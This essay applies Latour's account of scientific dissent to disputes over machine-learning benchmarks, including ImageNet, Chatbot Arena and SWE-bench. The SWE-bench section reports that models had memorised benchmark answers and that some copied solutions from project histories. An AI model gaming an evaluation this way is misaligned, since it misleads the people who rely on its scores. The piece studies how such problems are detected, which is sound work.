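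The dissenter now becomes rude and tries to separate the Professor from his endorphin. He attempts several trials of strength, which test whether the link between a claim and its support can be broken. He asks what is in the vial labelled "endorphin". The Professor shows him a record book with a matching code, but the book is another text that someone could have falsified. So the Professor shows him the glass columns that separate brain extract into portions by how fast its ingredients travel. The dissenter objects that hundreds of substances might travel at the same speed. The Professor takes him to a newer machine, which forces each portion through a column at very high pressure and draws a single peak if the material is pure. To doubt that peak, the dissenter would have to challenge the machine's manufacturer and optics that goes back to Newton.

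The dissenter does not contest this, but asks how anyone knows that the pure substance is endorphin. They return to the gut. Only two of the pure portions affect it, the effect increases with further purification, and the curve matches that of commercial morphine. The Professor has done this 32 times. The dissenter says he is impressed and leaves.

Each of his doubts led to a black box that was older than the claim and that more people relied on. He could have disputed the columns or the optics next, but every further question would have used up more of his time and goodwill. Latour describes this as running out of resources, which is partly right. But the dissenter also has a good reason to stop, because a machine that has separated substances correctly in many other laboratories is probably doing so in this one.

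### The missing prism

A real visit, to Nancy in 1904, had the opposite result. The French physicist René Blondlot had announced a new kind of radiation in 1903, a few years after the discovery of X-rays, and named it the N-ray after his city. Hines, in *What Ever Happened to n-Rays?*, counts at least 30 papers that confirmed the rays in less than a year. Physicists in several other laboratories could not detect the rays. The American physicist Robert Wood went to Nancy to see for himself, and described the visit in a letter to *Nature* that Hines reprints.

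In the main experiment, an aluminium prism was supposed to bend the rays and spread them into a spectrum. The experimenter moved a thin line of phosphorescent paint through this spectrum in the dark, and located the rays by noting where the line grew brighter. Wood saw no change in brightness. He then removed the prism without telling anyone, and the experimenter went on finding the rays in the same places. Wood also asked the experimenter and his assistant to work out from the paint whether the prism's edge pointed left or right. They were wrong all three times, and blamed fatigue. In another demonstration, a steel file held near the eyes was supposed to make a dimly lit clock easier to read. When Wood secretly replaced the file with a piece of wood of the same shape, his host still saw the clock more clearly.

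According to Latour, Wood broke the link between Blondlot and his rays, which the Professor's visitor had failed to do with the Professor and endorphin. Most of the evidence in Wood's letter consists of people reporting what they saw, so Latour isn't quite right to say that the prism generated the rays and that they inscribed themselves on a screen. The exceptions were some photographs of a spark, taken with and without the rays. The experimenter had shifted the photographic plate by hand every five seconds, knowing which exposure was which, and the spark's brightness varied by about a quarter on its own.

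This difference matters more than Latour suggests. The pen in the Professor's laboratory draws the same curve whoever is watching, but in Nancy the readings depended on the experimenter's eyesight and expectations. Wood proposed a remedy that would have taken about a day. One person would switch between two sealed screens that looked alike, only one of which let N-rays through, and another would expose the plates without knowing which screen was in place.

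Latour uses the two visits to redefine "objective" and "subjective". A spokesperson is objective when every attempt to break the links between him and what he speaks for has failed, and subjective when those links have broken and he seems to speak only for himself. On this view, the words describe the results of trials so far, and a new trial can change which one applies. Blondlot was objective for about a year, until people stopped discussing the place of N-rays in physics and began discussing autosuggestion.

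Latour's account describes what happened to Blondlot's standing well, but his experiments less well. The prism made no difference to the results even before Wood removed it, so the observations already reflected the observers rather than any rays in 1903, when many physicists still thought otherwise.

### Four ways to build a better laboratory

Dissenters who can't break a link during a visit but won't give up need a laboratory of their own. Latour calls this a counter-laboratory, one built or better equipped to dispute another laboratory's claim. Equal equipment tends to produce a stalemate, so the dissenter has to outdo the claim's author. Latour describes four ways of doing this, and returns several times to the dispute between Schally and Guillemin over GHRH.

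A sceptic can borrow more black boxes and use them earlier in the argument. Schally had tested his material by its effect on cartilage in the shinbones of rats. Guillemin tried the same test and reported that the results were erratic and that various other chemicals might cause the same growth. He replaced it with a culture of rat pituitary cells and measured how much growth hormone they released by radioimmunoassay, the antibody test that Schally had questioned in 1971. This took several technicians and up to a week, but it gave much clearer results. A physiologist with a little training could quibble about the cartilage test, but needed to know molecular biology, immunology and the physics of radioactivity to quibble about the cell culture.

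Latour uses the work of the German bacteriologist Robert Koch to show the advantage of doing this early. Biologists used to grow microbes in liquids such as urine, where only a trained eye could detect them, so critics could dispute whether a flask contained any. Koch grew them on a solid surface, where they formed coloured patches that anyone could see. His critics could still argue about what the microbes did, but they could no longer stop him at the first step.

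A sceptic can also make the opponent's supporters change sides. The manager does this to Bill by holding a secret ballot, in which 9 per cent of the workers vote to continue the strike and 80 per cent would settle for a 2 per cent rise. In the 1860s the naturalist Félix Pouchet tried to do it to Louis Pasteur. Pasteur held that any micro-organisms that appear in a sterile liquid come from outside it. He opened flasks of sterilised infusion at low altitude, where they became contaminated, and high in the Alps, where they stayed clear. Pouchet took flasks of sterilised hay infusion up the Pyrenees, and they soon swarmed with micro-organisms, so the same kind of evidence now supported both men.

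Pasteur answered that the mercury in Pouchet's apparatus had carried germs into the flasks. Anyone siding with Pouchet now had to rule out contamination from the equipment as well as from the air, which Latour says left Pouchet isolated. Latour adds in an endnote that the controversy later resumed. Biologists eventually found that hay can carry bacterial spores that survive boiling, so Pouchet may have accurately reported what he saw in his flasks but drawn the wrong conclusion.

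A change of statistics can also win supporters over, without any new experiment. Latour's example is a dispute between two British statisticians, George Yule and Karl Pearson, about how to measure the association between two yes-or-no characteristics, such as vaccination and survival. In an invented example, 95 of 100 vaccinated patients survive and 5 die, while 70 of 100 unvaccinated patients survive and 30 die. Yule's coefficient compares the products of the diagonally opposite counts:

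(95 × 30 − 5 × 70) / (95 × 30 + 5 × 70) = 0.78

A result of 0 means no association, and 1 means that at least one combination, such as death after vaccination, never occurred. Pearson wanted to compare yes-or-no characteristics like these with continuous ones such as height, because he hoped to show that intelligence was inherited. He assumed that each yes or no was a crude reading of a hidden quantity that varied smoothly, and estimated the correlation between the hidden quantities. For the same 200 patients, his method gives about 0.6. Yule objected that the assumption was arbitrary. A critic can dispute either figure without a laboratory, but needs enough mathematics to dispute the assumption behind it.

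A bolder way is to bring in something that neither side knew about. Guillemin's group put purified brain extract on the pituitary cells and expected them to release more growth hormone, but they released less. Guillemin reprimanded his collaborator Paul Brazeau and had him repeat the experiment, but the third attempt gave the same result. The group could doubt the cell culture, Brazeau's competence, or their own idea of what was in the extract. They gave up their idea and named the new substance somatostatin, because it blocked the body's growth. The result gave them a decisive lead over Schally, who now seemed to have been looking for the wrong thing. Anyone who wanted to contradict them had to explain what else was making the cells release less hormone.

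Latour says that a new object is at first only a list of its responses to trials, and polonium is the best example. Pierre and Marie Curie found that the ore pitchblende contained something strongly radioactive. Hydrogen sulphide made it settle out of an acid solution while uranium and thorium stayed dissolved, so it was neither of those. Lead, copper, arsenic, antimony and bismuth settle out too, but further reagents ruled out all but bismuth. The Curies then heated the material in a vacuum to 700°C. Bismuth stayed in the hottest part of the tube, and a black deposit gathered in the cooler part. After several rounds the deposit was 400 times as active as uranium. A sceptic now had to name a known element that would have behaved like this in every test.

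The first definition of somatostatin didn't last long either. Another laboratory found it in the pancreas, where it also inhibited insulin production, so biologists had to add to the list of effects that defined it. Episodes like this lead Latour to define reality as whatever resists trials of strength. That definition fits Brazeau's cells well, because they kept giving a result that nobody in the room wanted.

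Finally, a laboratory can turn its new objects into routine equipment. Guillemin's group soon used somatostatin as a stable ingredient in the test it used to search for GHRH. The Professor's demonstration also depended on earlier discoveries and inventions that had become routine. A chemist had isolated morphine in about 1804, the French physiologist Étienne-Jules Marey had developed the pen recorder later in the century, and someone had discovered that gut keeps contracting after the animal dies. Anyone who wants to dispute the claim about endorphin has to either accept these earlier results or dispute them too.

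Latour concludes that laboratories can only grow, because nobody can join a dispute with fewer resources than the people already in it. That seems too strong, because routine equipment also makes dissent easier. Once a supplier sells purified somatostatin, a newcomer can test a claim about it without repeating years of purification.

### Why repeating an experiment may not settle it

Someone who replicates an experiment repeats it to see whether the same result appears, while someone who builds a counter-laboratory tries to do something harder to dispute. The original author can reply to either. He can call a failed replication a bad copy, and if the counter-laboratory's better instrument finds nothing, he can call it a different experiment. Machine learning researchers face the same two replies when they rebuild a benchmark's test set.

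The physicist Joseph Weber used both replies. In 1969 he announced that he had detected gravitational waves, faint disturbances that Einstein's theory of gravity predicts. His detector recorded tiny vibrations in a large aluminium bar. Nautilus' *Gravity Waves and Neutrinos* puts his rate of detection at about a thousand times what the theory allowed. Six other groups looked for the waves and found nothing. Feiten's *Detecting Gravitational Radiation*, a summary of the dispute, reports that Weber criticised all six experiments and that his own critics found fault with five of them.

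The sociologist Harry Collins followed the dispute from 1972 and used it to describe a circle he called the experimenter's regress, which he sums up in *Gravitational waves and scientific realism* (Collins, 2018). Experiments depend on skills that nobody can fully write down, so the only sure sign that someone has done one properly is that it gives the right result. But if people disagree about the right result, they have no agreed way to tell good experiments from bad ones. Physicists needed a good detector to know whether gravitational waves reach the Earth, but they couldn't know whether a detector was good without knowing whether it should have found any. The physicists Collins interviewed said they also considered an experimenter's personality, university, nationality and past failures.

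The regress arises only when nobody knows what should happen. Collins had also studied physicists trying to copy a new type of laser. They often failed, but everyone could tell when a laser was working.

An obvious way out of the circle is calibration, or testing an instrument on a known signal. Weber's critics fed pulses of known energy into their detectors and found them in the data, while Weber's method of analysis missed such pulses. Collins (1985) answers in *Changing Order* that this persuades only people who accept that the pulses resemble gravitational waves, and that Weber could have held out longer by denying the resemblance. One physicist objected that an electric pulse at one end of a bar is not equivalent to a wave that acts on the whole bar at once. Weber argued that if his method missed short pulses but found the waves, the waves were not short pulses.

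The physicist and philosopher Allan Franklin thinks Collins made the critics' position look weaker than it was. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics* (1998) sets out his case. The critics exchanged data and analysis programs and confirmed one another's results. They also ran Weber's preferred analysis on their own data, in case their method was missing gravitational waves, and still found nothing. Franklin admits that physicists had no formal rule for how many such checks were enough, but he still considers their judgement reasonable.

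Franklin's checks make the reasoning less circular, because they gave physicists ways to judge a detector other than by whether it found waves. Collins is right that somebody still had to persuade the community to act on them. One critic published an especially forceful attack on Weber. A member of that critic's group said, in a remark Feiten quotes from Collins's book, that an ordinary paper reporting no waves "would have just sunk without trace".

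Collins argues that more equipment cannot end a dispute until people agree whose experiments were competent, whereas Latour argues that people agree when one side no longer has the resources to continue. Weber fits neither account perfectly. He went on defending his results until he died in 2000, although most physicists had made up their minds in about 1975. According to Nautilus, he published a detailed defence in 1976 showing an excess of signals at several detection thresholds, but nobody thought it worth answering.

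Latour uses Weber as an example of borrowing black boxes. He suggests that a vastly more sensitive antenna would have made the sceptics look unreasonable, though he concedes that in this case it made no difference. Physicists did build better detectors. One of them explained, in remarks published by Cardiff University, that a low-temperature antenna able to detect the predicted events would also show very clearly whatever Weber was seeing. Collins counts about half a dozen later claims from detectors more sensitive than Weber's, all of which physicists rejected.

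Physicists accepted the September 2015 detection of gravitational waves, which came from instruments with four-kilometre arms that could register changes in length of a ten-thousandth of a proton's diameter. Managers had earlier hidden fake signals in the data to see how the scientists would handle them, a test that loosely resembled Wood's with the screens. Collins notes that physicists can now judge a new detector by whether it finds waves, which was impossible in Weber's day.

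### When a cheap objection is enough

Several claims in this section were successfully challenged with few resources, although Latour's account implies that a claim that was expensive to produce is also expensive to challenge. Wood needed about three hours and a dark room. Veber and his colleagues damaged Schally's claim about GHRH by comparing two sequences of amino acids. Finding Weber's mistakes took care but not a bigger detector. He admitted a programming error that had created false coincidences between his two detectors, and he once reported coincidences between recordings made four hours apart.

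Latour could point out that he calls the counter-laboratory the "rarest outcome", for dissenters who have no easier way to object. He could add that easy objections often rely on a great deal of work that other people have already done. Veber's comparison took little effort because chemists had spent years determining the sequence of haemoglobin. Wood's trick was so damaging partly because skilled physicists had spent months failing to find N-rays, and his letter explained why. Weber's errors hurt him more because six other groups had built detectors and found nothing.

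His best reply is that discrediting a claim takes far fewer resources than replacing it. After Schally's structure lost its credibility, physiologists still didn't know what the hormone was. Guillemin's group needed the cell culture, the radioimmunoassay and an unusual tumour to identify it. A simple objection could show that Weber had not detected gravitational waves, but detecting them required a very expensive instrument.

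This answers most of the objection, but it doesn't justify Latour's statement that the difficulty of dissent is "entirely determined by the authors whose claims one wishes to dispute". Blondlot was famous and had dozens of supporting papers, which should have made him hard to challenge. Wood could challenge him in an afternoon because the prism had no effect on what the observers reported, and more papers would not have changed that.

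## How researchers have challenged machine learning benchmarks

A benchmark resembles the laboratories Latour described. Authors present its scores as evidence that one model is better than another. To challenge that evidence, a sceptic has to find out how people made the dataset or build another one, because recalculating the scores achieves little. The researchers who have done this generally don't use Latour's terms, so matching their work to his four strategies is an interpretation.

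Freiesleben and Zezulka set out when a test score predicts how a model will do on new examples. The test examples must be independent of the model, so nobody may train the model on them. They must also be a large enough random sample of the kind of example in question. A leaderboard doesn't show whether these conditions hold or whether the answers used for scoring are correct.

### Rebuilding the ImageNet test set

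ImageNet is a huge collection of photographs labelled with nouns. Computer vision researchers long used a 1,000-category subset of it as their main benchmark, and by 2019 they had spent most of a decade comparing models on the same 50,000 test images. Many suspected that they had gradually picked methods that worked on those particular images but might not work as well on new ones.

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tested whether models would perform as well on new images by building a new test set with the original method. They took photographs from a similar period on Flickr, the image-sharing site that ImageNet's makers had used. Like the makers, they hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. The workers saw grids of 48 images and selected those that showed a given object, with at least ten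 people judging each image. The researchers included some original test images in the grids so they could compare how often workers selected old and new ones. They chose 10,000 new images and ran dozens of published models on them. They also rebuilt the test set of CIFAR-10, a smaller benchmark, with 2,000 new images that two graduate students labelled.

Every model did worse. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. But the models finished in almost the same order. On ImageNet a straight line fits the results closely:

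new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

A model that got 70 per cent of the old images right would therefore get about 57.5 per cent of the new ones, and a model at 80 per cent would get about 68.6. The better model's lead would grow from 10 points to about 11. If years of tuning had fitted the models to the old images, the newest models should have lost the most accuracy on the new ones, and the lead should have shrunk.

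Recht and colleagues concluded that their new images were slightly harder. To check how much the choice of images mattered, they made another test set from the same photographs, using only those that the most workers had selected. The models scored about 2 points higher on this set than on the original, but about 12 points lower on the main new set. Both new sets contained correctly labelled pictures, yet changing the rule for choosing them changed the scores by about as much as the difference between the weakest and strongest neural networks of the previous six years, excluding the very earliest.

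In one reply, *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020), Logan Engstrom and colleagues made a mild version of the complaint that a replication is a bad copy. They argued that ten workers give only a rough idea of how recognisable an image is. Some of the new images had scored well because a few generous workers happened to judge them, so matching old and new images by score let in pictures that were harder to recognise. After correcting for this, they could not explain about 3.6 points of the 11.7-point drop in accuracy.

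This is closest to Latour's strategy of making an opponent's supporters change sides. Pouchet had used Pasteur's kind of flask against him, and Recht and colleagues tested ImageNet using its own photo source, its labour market and the models that had made it famous. The models' results mostly still supported ImageNet. The study made it hard to believe that a score of 83 per cent measured how well a model recognises objects in general, but easier to believe that the model with the higher score was the better one. Since most people used ImageNet to compare models, I think the study strengthened the benchmark.

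The challenge also took little computing power, because most of the models' makers had published them already trained. The main expense was paying the workers. The new test set, ImageNetV2, has since become a routine tool for checking new vision models. Turning a result into a routine tool is the last of Latour's strategies.

### Wrong answers in the answer key

Recht and colleagues took the original labels as given. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) checked the labels in ten widely used test sets of images, text and sound. Checking every label by hand would have cost too much, so they used trained models to find examples where a model confidently predicted a different label. Five Mechanical Turk workers then reviewed each of these examples, or a sample of them in the two largest datasets. If fewer than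 three of the five agreed with the original label, the researchers counted it as an error.

The workers rejected the original label in about half of these cases. Northcutt and colleagues estimate that at least 3.3 per cent of labels are wrong on average, with rates ranging from 0.15 per cent in MNIST to about 10 per cent in QuickDraw, a collection of sketches. For ImageNet they confirmed 2,916 errors in 50,000 images, or 6 per cent. Experts then examined a sample that included images the models had not flagged. They spent 67 seconds on each image, compared with the workers' five, and found problems with 16 per cent of the unflagged ones. That would put ImageNet's true error rate nearer 20 per cent.

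Correcting the labels barely changed the overall ranking of 34 ImageNet models. It changed greatly only on the images whose labels the workers had corrected. On those images, NASNet, a large model that came first by the original labels, fell to 29th by the corrected ones, while the small ResNet-18 rose from last to first. Northcutt and colleagues suggest that large models had learned the labellers' habitual mistakes. This is plausible, but some reversal was inevitable, because a model that gives an image's original, wrong label cannot also give the corrected one. Label errors are a greater practical concern in messier data. In a simulation, ResNet-18 overtook the larger ResNet-50 once the share of these mislabelled images rose from about 3 to 9 per cent.

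Northcutt and colleagues used other people's black boxes, including models already trained on ImageNet, which helped find ImageNet's mistakes. This reduced the work required. Five judgements on each of ImageNet's 5,440 suspicious images, at five seconds per judgement, take about 38 hours.

### A new set of faces

In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru disputed the accuracy of commercial software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. Lighter-skinned people made up about 80 and 86 per cent of two existing face datasets they examined, so a service could do well on these datasets while failing on darker faces. Buolamwini and Gebru collected portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They labelled each portrait by gender and, using a scale from dermatology, by skin type. A dermatologist made the final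 decision on skin type.

They tested services from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii. Overall, the services classified between 88 and 94 per cent of the faces correctly. Their error rates were no higher than 0.8 per cent for lighter-skinned men, but ranged from 20.8 to 34.7 per cent for darker-skinned women.

IBM responded by running a similar test on a new version of its service, and reported an error rate of about 3.5 per cent for darker-skinned women. Microsoft also announced large improvements. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini retested the services for *Actionable Auditing* (2019) and found that all three companies had cut their error rates for darker-skinned women by 17 to 31 percentage points. They also tested Amazon's service, which misclassified 31 per cent of the darker-skinned women.

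Amazon replied that guessing gender is a different task from matching a face to an identity, and that the researchers had not used the confidence threshold it recommended to police. The tasks do differ, and a high error rate in one doesn't prove a high error rate in the other. But Amazon also sold gender classification, and its reply did not address the finding about that product. Amazon suspended police use of its face recognition service in June 2020, during the protests over the murder of George Floyd, so the audit was at most one of the reasons.

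Gender Shades is the best example of bringing in a new object. The usual accuracy figures did not show the error rate for darker-skinned women, which anyone defending the commercial services it tested now had to explain. Buolamwini and Gebru measured that rate with a carefully chosen set of portraits. They did not need access to the companies' code or training data because the services would classify a photograph for any customer.

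### ImageNet's categories for people

In *Excavating AI*, the researcher Kate Crawford and the artist Trevor Paglen challenged the categories ImageNet used to label people. The benchmark version of ImageNet contains few of these categories, but the full collection had 2,833. Crawford and Paglen traced them to WordNet, a database of English words from the 1980s whose nouns ImageNet's makers had adopted. Some categories were harmless, such as "grandfather", but others were slurs or moral judgements that workers had attached to photographs of strangers. Workers had labelled a child in sunglasses "failure" and "loser", and a pregnant woman asleep on a plane "snob".

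Crawford and Paglen trained a model on only ImageNet's person categories and put it online in 2019 as *ImageNet Roulette*. Visitors could upload a photo of themselves and see how the model labeled them. In Latour's terms, the labels that had supported the claim that ImageNet covered the world of objects became evidence against it. To make this challenge, Crawford and Paglen needed little more than the public dataset and enough computing power to train one model.

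That September, ImageNet's maintainers announced that they had judged 1,593 of the person categories unsafe and would remove them, along with about 600,000 images. They said they had been working on the problem for a year, and the person categories were already offline when Crawford and Paglen's essay appeared. The publicity may still have hurried the announcement.

The removal did not affect the benchmark's rankings, which had never depended on these categories, and it could not reach copies that people had already downloaded. Unlike the errors found in the label audit, this problem could not have been fixed by relabelling. Workers who can tell from a photograph that an animal is a tiger and not a cheetah still cannot tell from one that somebody is a failure, however many of them agree.

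### The dispute over Chatbot Arena

Language models created a new difficulty, because a fixed set of questions can't easily capture how people use them. Chatbot Arena, which started in 2023, lets visitors type any request, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. It turns the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method also used to rank players in sports. On the scale the Arena uses, the chance that model A beats model B is:

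1 / (1 + 10^((score of B − score of A) / 400))

Two models with equal scores each win half the time, and a model with a 100-point lead wins about 64 per cent of the time.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed about two million of these contests and found that some companies had privately tested several versions of a model and published only the score of the version they released. Meta had 27 private versions in the Arena before it released its Llama 4 models, and Google had 10. The researchers found none from academic laboratories. Each score is partly luck, because it depends on a limited number of votes. A company that picks the highest-scoring of several versions tends to pick a lucky one, so its score will on average be too high.

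To see this happen, the researchers entered two identical copies of a model. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097. The researchers also simulated the effect, but the paper gives inconsistent figures for the gain, about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 from twenty in another.

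LMArena, the Arena's operator, disputed nearly all of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. By its calculation, a company that tests 50 versions gains about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and the gain disappears as new votes arrive. It pointed out that the two identical models' scores were within each other's margins of error. It also said its policy on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and was open to everyone.

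The operators are right that new votes remove the luck, but private testing still lets a company find out which version the Arena's voters prefer. LMArena considers this good because it helps companies identify their best models. Singh and colleagues think it rewards models for suiting the Arena. They trained a model on varying amounts of Arena data, and its win rate on ArenaHard, a test designed to mimic the Arena, rose from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent, with limited benefits on other tasks. LMArena objected that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and uses a language model as the judge. The experiment supports the concern but does not show how much the real leaderboard was affected.

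One disagreement between LMArena and the researchers, over the share of contests that went to open models, was smaller than it looked. LMArena accused the researchers of reporting 8.8 per cent when the true figure was 40.9. The paper's 8.8 per cent covers only fully open-source models. Adding models whose makers release the weights but not everything else brings the paper's total to 38.6 per cent.

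The programmer Simon Willison complained that the Arena's first public reply skipped the most interesting point, that companies could choose the best of dozens of scores and withhold the rest. The operators later promised to mark a model's score as provisional until 2,000 new votes came in if its maker had tested more than ten versions at once. They did not agree to Singh and colleagues' request to publish every private score. NeurIPS accepted *The Leaderboard Illusion* in 2025, and its abstract now refers to "one provider" instead of Meta.

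The challenge resembles Yule's objection to Pearson, because the critics accepted the votes and attacked an assumption behind the statistics. It also depended on unusual access, since several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which had its own models in the Arena. They became suspicious when one of these models appeared in fewer contests than they expected, and they could test their theory by entering private versions. Cohere also competes with the companies they criticised, as they acknowledge in the paper.

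### The end of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench tests whether a model can fix real software, using problems that programmers had already solved in 12 open-source projects. The model receives a description of the problem and the code as it was before the fix, and its solution has to pass tests it isn't shown. In 2024 OpenAI had engineers review 1,699 of the problems, with three engineers checking each one, and published the best 500 as SWE-bench Verified. AI companies soon began quoting their scores on it whenever they released a model.

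In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting these scores, and explained why in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). Its staff had examined 138 problems that its model o3 failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4 per cent of the problems. In one case, the hidden tests required a function called "get_annotation", a name that the problem description never mentioned, so a correct solution that used another name would have failed.

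These 82 or so faulty problems make up about 16 per cent of the benchmark, so a model working only from the descriptions would have trouble scoring much above 84 per cent. The best score at the time was 80.9 per cent. But OpenAI had deliberately picked problems that were difficult for its model, so the 59.4 per cent can't be applied to the other 362 problems.

The audit also found that models had been trained on some of the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. Its reasoning on one of them included when a later version of the software had introduced a feature that the hidden tests required. OpenAI then used another model to question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about the benchmark. All three reproduced details of the original repairs, and Gemini did so for one problem when given only the problem's ID. Training on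 the answers breaks the condition that test examples be independent of the model, though these findings don't show how many points it added to the companies' scores.

The memorised repairs were a new object in Latour's sense, and anyone who defended a high score now had to rule them out. The benchmark also lost its most important supporter, the company that had built the Verified version. The audit took more than 800 reviews by engineers and about 32,000 attempts by o3, assuming it attempted every problem 64 times.

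OpenAI recommended switching to SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark from the data company Scale AI. Scale AI had reported that models scoring over 70 per cent on SWE-bench Verified did far worse on Pro. But within eight months the best score on Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* dates to 8 July 2026. An automated filter had flagged 286 tasks. AI agents working with a researcher judged 200 of them broken, and five engineers per task, working separately, put the number at 249.

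The analytics firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark in June, because some models were copying solutions from the projects' histories. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that after the firm replaced the benchmark, OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.5, rose from 65 to 76 points in its ranking of coding agents and overtook Anthropic's Claude Code, running Opus 4.8. Codex had scored only 31 on the old benchmark, compared with between 64 and 84 on the firm's other tests.

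OpenAI therefore had an interest in discrediting SWE-bench Pro, although Artificial Analysis made its decision earlier and for a different reason. The change in ranking shows that the reassuring result for ImageNet doesn't hold for every benchmark. The comparison is loose, because Recht and colleagues rebuilt the same test, while Artificial Analysis replaced one test with another.

### Who can afford to dissent

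Anyone with a modest budget could repeat most of the work on ImageNet, because the images, labels and many of the trained models were public. Outsiders can pay to query the leading language models, which are closed, but can't inspect their training data to see whether it contains a benchmark's answers. OpenAI learned about one contaminated problem by reading its own model's reasoning, which it does not normally show customers in full.

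Some benchmarks are also closed. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) examines the risks of private evaluators, organisations that hide some or all of how they test models. They have good reason to hide their questions, since companies could otherwise train on them, but this also prevents outsiders from checking the questions for mistakes.

FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems, illustrates the trade-off. Expert mathematicians wrote and checked the problems, and Epoch AI, the research group that runs the benchmark, kept them unpublished. In May 2026 *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* describes the corrected version, which addressed errors in 42 per cent. Epoch AI deserves credit for looking for errors and publishing what it found, but hardly anyone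 else could have checked the problems without access to them.

This gives some support to Latour's view that dissent takes more resources over time. The people best placed to challenge a benchmark now often work for companies that compete on it, such as Cohere and OpenAI. In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) proposes that every leaderboard should have an audit trail that includes audit results, checks for leaked answers, the unstated requirements that tests impose, and a second score on any cleaner set of questions. Outsiders could check this trail if the leaderboard's operators agreed to publish it.

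Several strong challenges needed few resources, though. Gender Shades successfully challenged three large companies with 1,270 portraits, even though their models were closed. Models have also made some audits much cheaper, as OpenAI noted when it withdrew its support for SWE-bench Pro. EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) describes a study by Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder. They gave 12 commercial models 5,406 questions from MMLU, a popular multiple-choice test, and looked for questions where the models' shared answer differed from the official one. Of 69 disputed questions, 63 had the wrong official answer.

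In an audit described in *From Small to Large* (2026), a model judged the official answers to 612 medical questions. A second reviewer, told to defend each official answer, still rejected 125. Removing those 125 questions raised the scores of all 12 models by two or three points but barely changed their ranking, much as correcting ImageNet's labels had done.

Agreement among models is weaker evidence than agreement among independent people. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) found 134 questions in a vision benchmark, about 9 per cent of the total, where every model with a usable answer chose the same option, which differed from the official answer. The paper treats these only as candidates for correction. When two of the models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 64 to 74 per cent of the time, compared with about 27 per cent when the researchers shuffled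 the questions. Suspicious answers are now easy to find, but someone who knows the subject still has to decide which are wrong.

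## How other people's interests are translated and kept in line

Most people ignore a technical claim or use it for something else instead of disputing it. The third chapter of *Science in Action* is about winning these people as allies by translating their interests, the last need that Denton and colleagues listed.

Latour begins that chapter with a dilemma. A claim or a machine stays with its maker unless other people take it up, but they may change it beyond recognition. He compares a new claim to a rugby ball, which lies on the grass until a player picks it up. He admits that the comparison soon fails, because a claim, unlike the ball, usually changes as it passes from person to person.

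In Latour's account, Rudolf Diesel faced both sides of the dilemma. He published a book and took out a patent for a perfect engine based on Carnot's theory of heat. Two German machine builders, MAN and Krupp, were interested because steam engines wasted so much energy, and MAN lent him engineers and tools. After four years of changes, the engine no longer worked on the principle in the patent. In June 1897 Diesel presented it to the public and began selling licences as if it were finished. The engines kept stalling and breaking, and one licensee after another wanted its money back. Diesel went bankrupt. A few MAN engineers continued with a new prototype that ran by day in a match factory and needed an overhaul every night. Around 1908 the firm could finally sell an engine that customers simply installed. At a meeting of naval architects in 1912, Diesel said that others had merely developed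 his engine, and several colleagues replied that it had little to do with his patent.

Someone in Diesel's position has to enrol other people, which means getting them to help build and spread the invention, and also has to make their behaviour predictable. These aims conflict because everyone who joins might alter the invention. Latour calls the solution translation, which he uses both in the ordinary sense of putting something into different words and in the geometric sense of moving a shape somewhere else. The builder restates what other people want and persuades them that a different route leads to it, and so gets them to take that route.

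### Five kinds of translation

The easiest method is to offer people something they already want. The anthropologist Franz Boas was fighting eugenicists, who explained human behaviour by biology. He sent Margaret Mead to Samoa, and she reported that, on one island, culture was too strong for biology to explain the crises of adolescence. Boas and his allies cited her report in every round of the argument, and for decades it was one of the hardest facts in anthropology. Derek Freeman later attacked it with the help of sociobiologists, who had found it a constant obstacle and gave him access to their publishers and press contacts. A builder who follows other people's interests in this way can't control where those interests lead. In Latour's version of a famous lecture in Berlin in 1890, Robert Koch only alluded to a possible vaccine against tuberculosis. The audience thought he said he had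 one and applauded wildly, and he didn't dare correct them.

The builder would prefer other people to drop their aims and adopt his, but they seldom have any reason to. Latour invents a rich businessman who wants scientists to find the nerve cells responsible for logical reasoning. They tell him this is premature and ask him to fund their research instead, so he ends up paying for studies of rats in mazes.

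Offering a detour is more realistic. In the early twentieth century, navies were building battleships with so much steel that their magnetic compasses stopped working properly. A group led by the inventor Elmer Sperry proposed a gyrocompass, which does not depend on magnetism, but had not yet built one that worked. Sperry asked the US Navy to fund the research so that its ships could later steer a straight course again. Such an offer appeals to people if their usual route is clearly blocked and the detour looks short. But nobody has a standard for measuring a detour's length. MAN grew worried about Diesel after a few years, while medical foundations kept funding Ernest Lawrence's huge particle accelerators at Berkeley because he argued that they would provide radiation to treat cancer.

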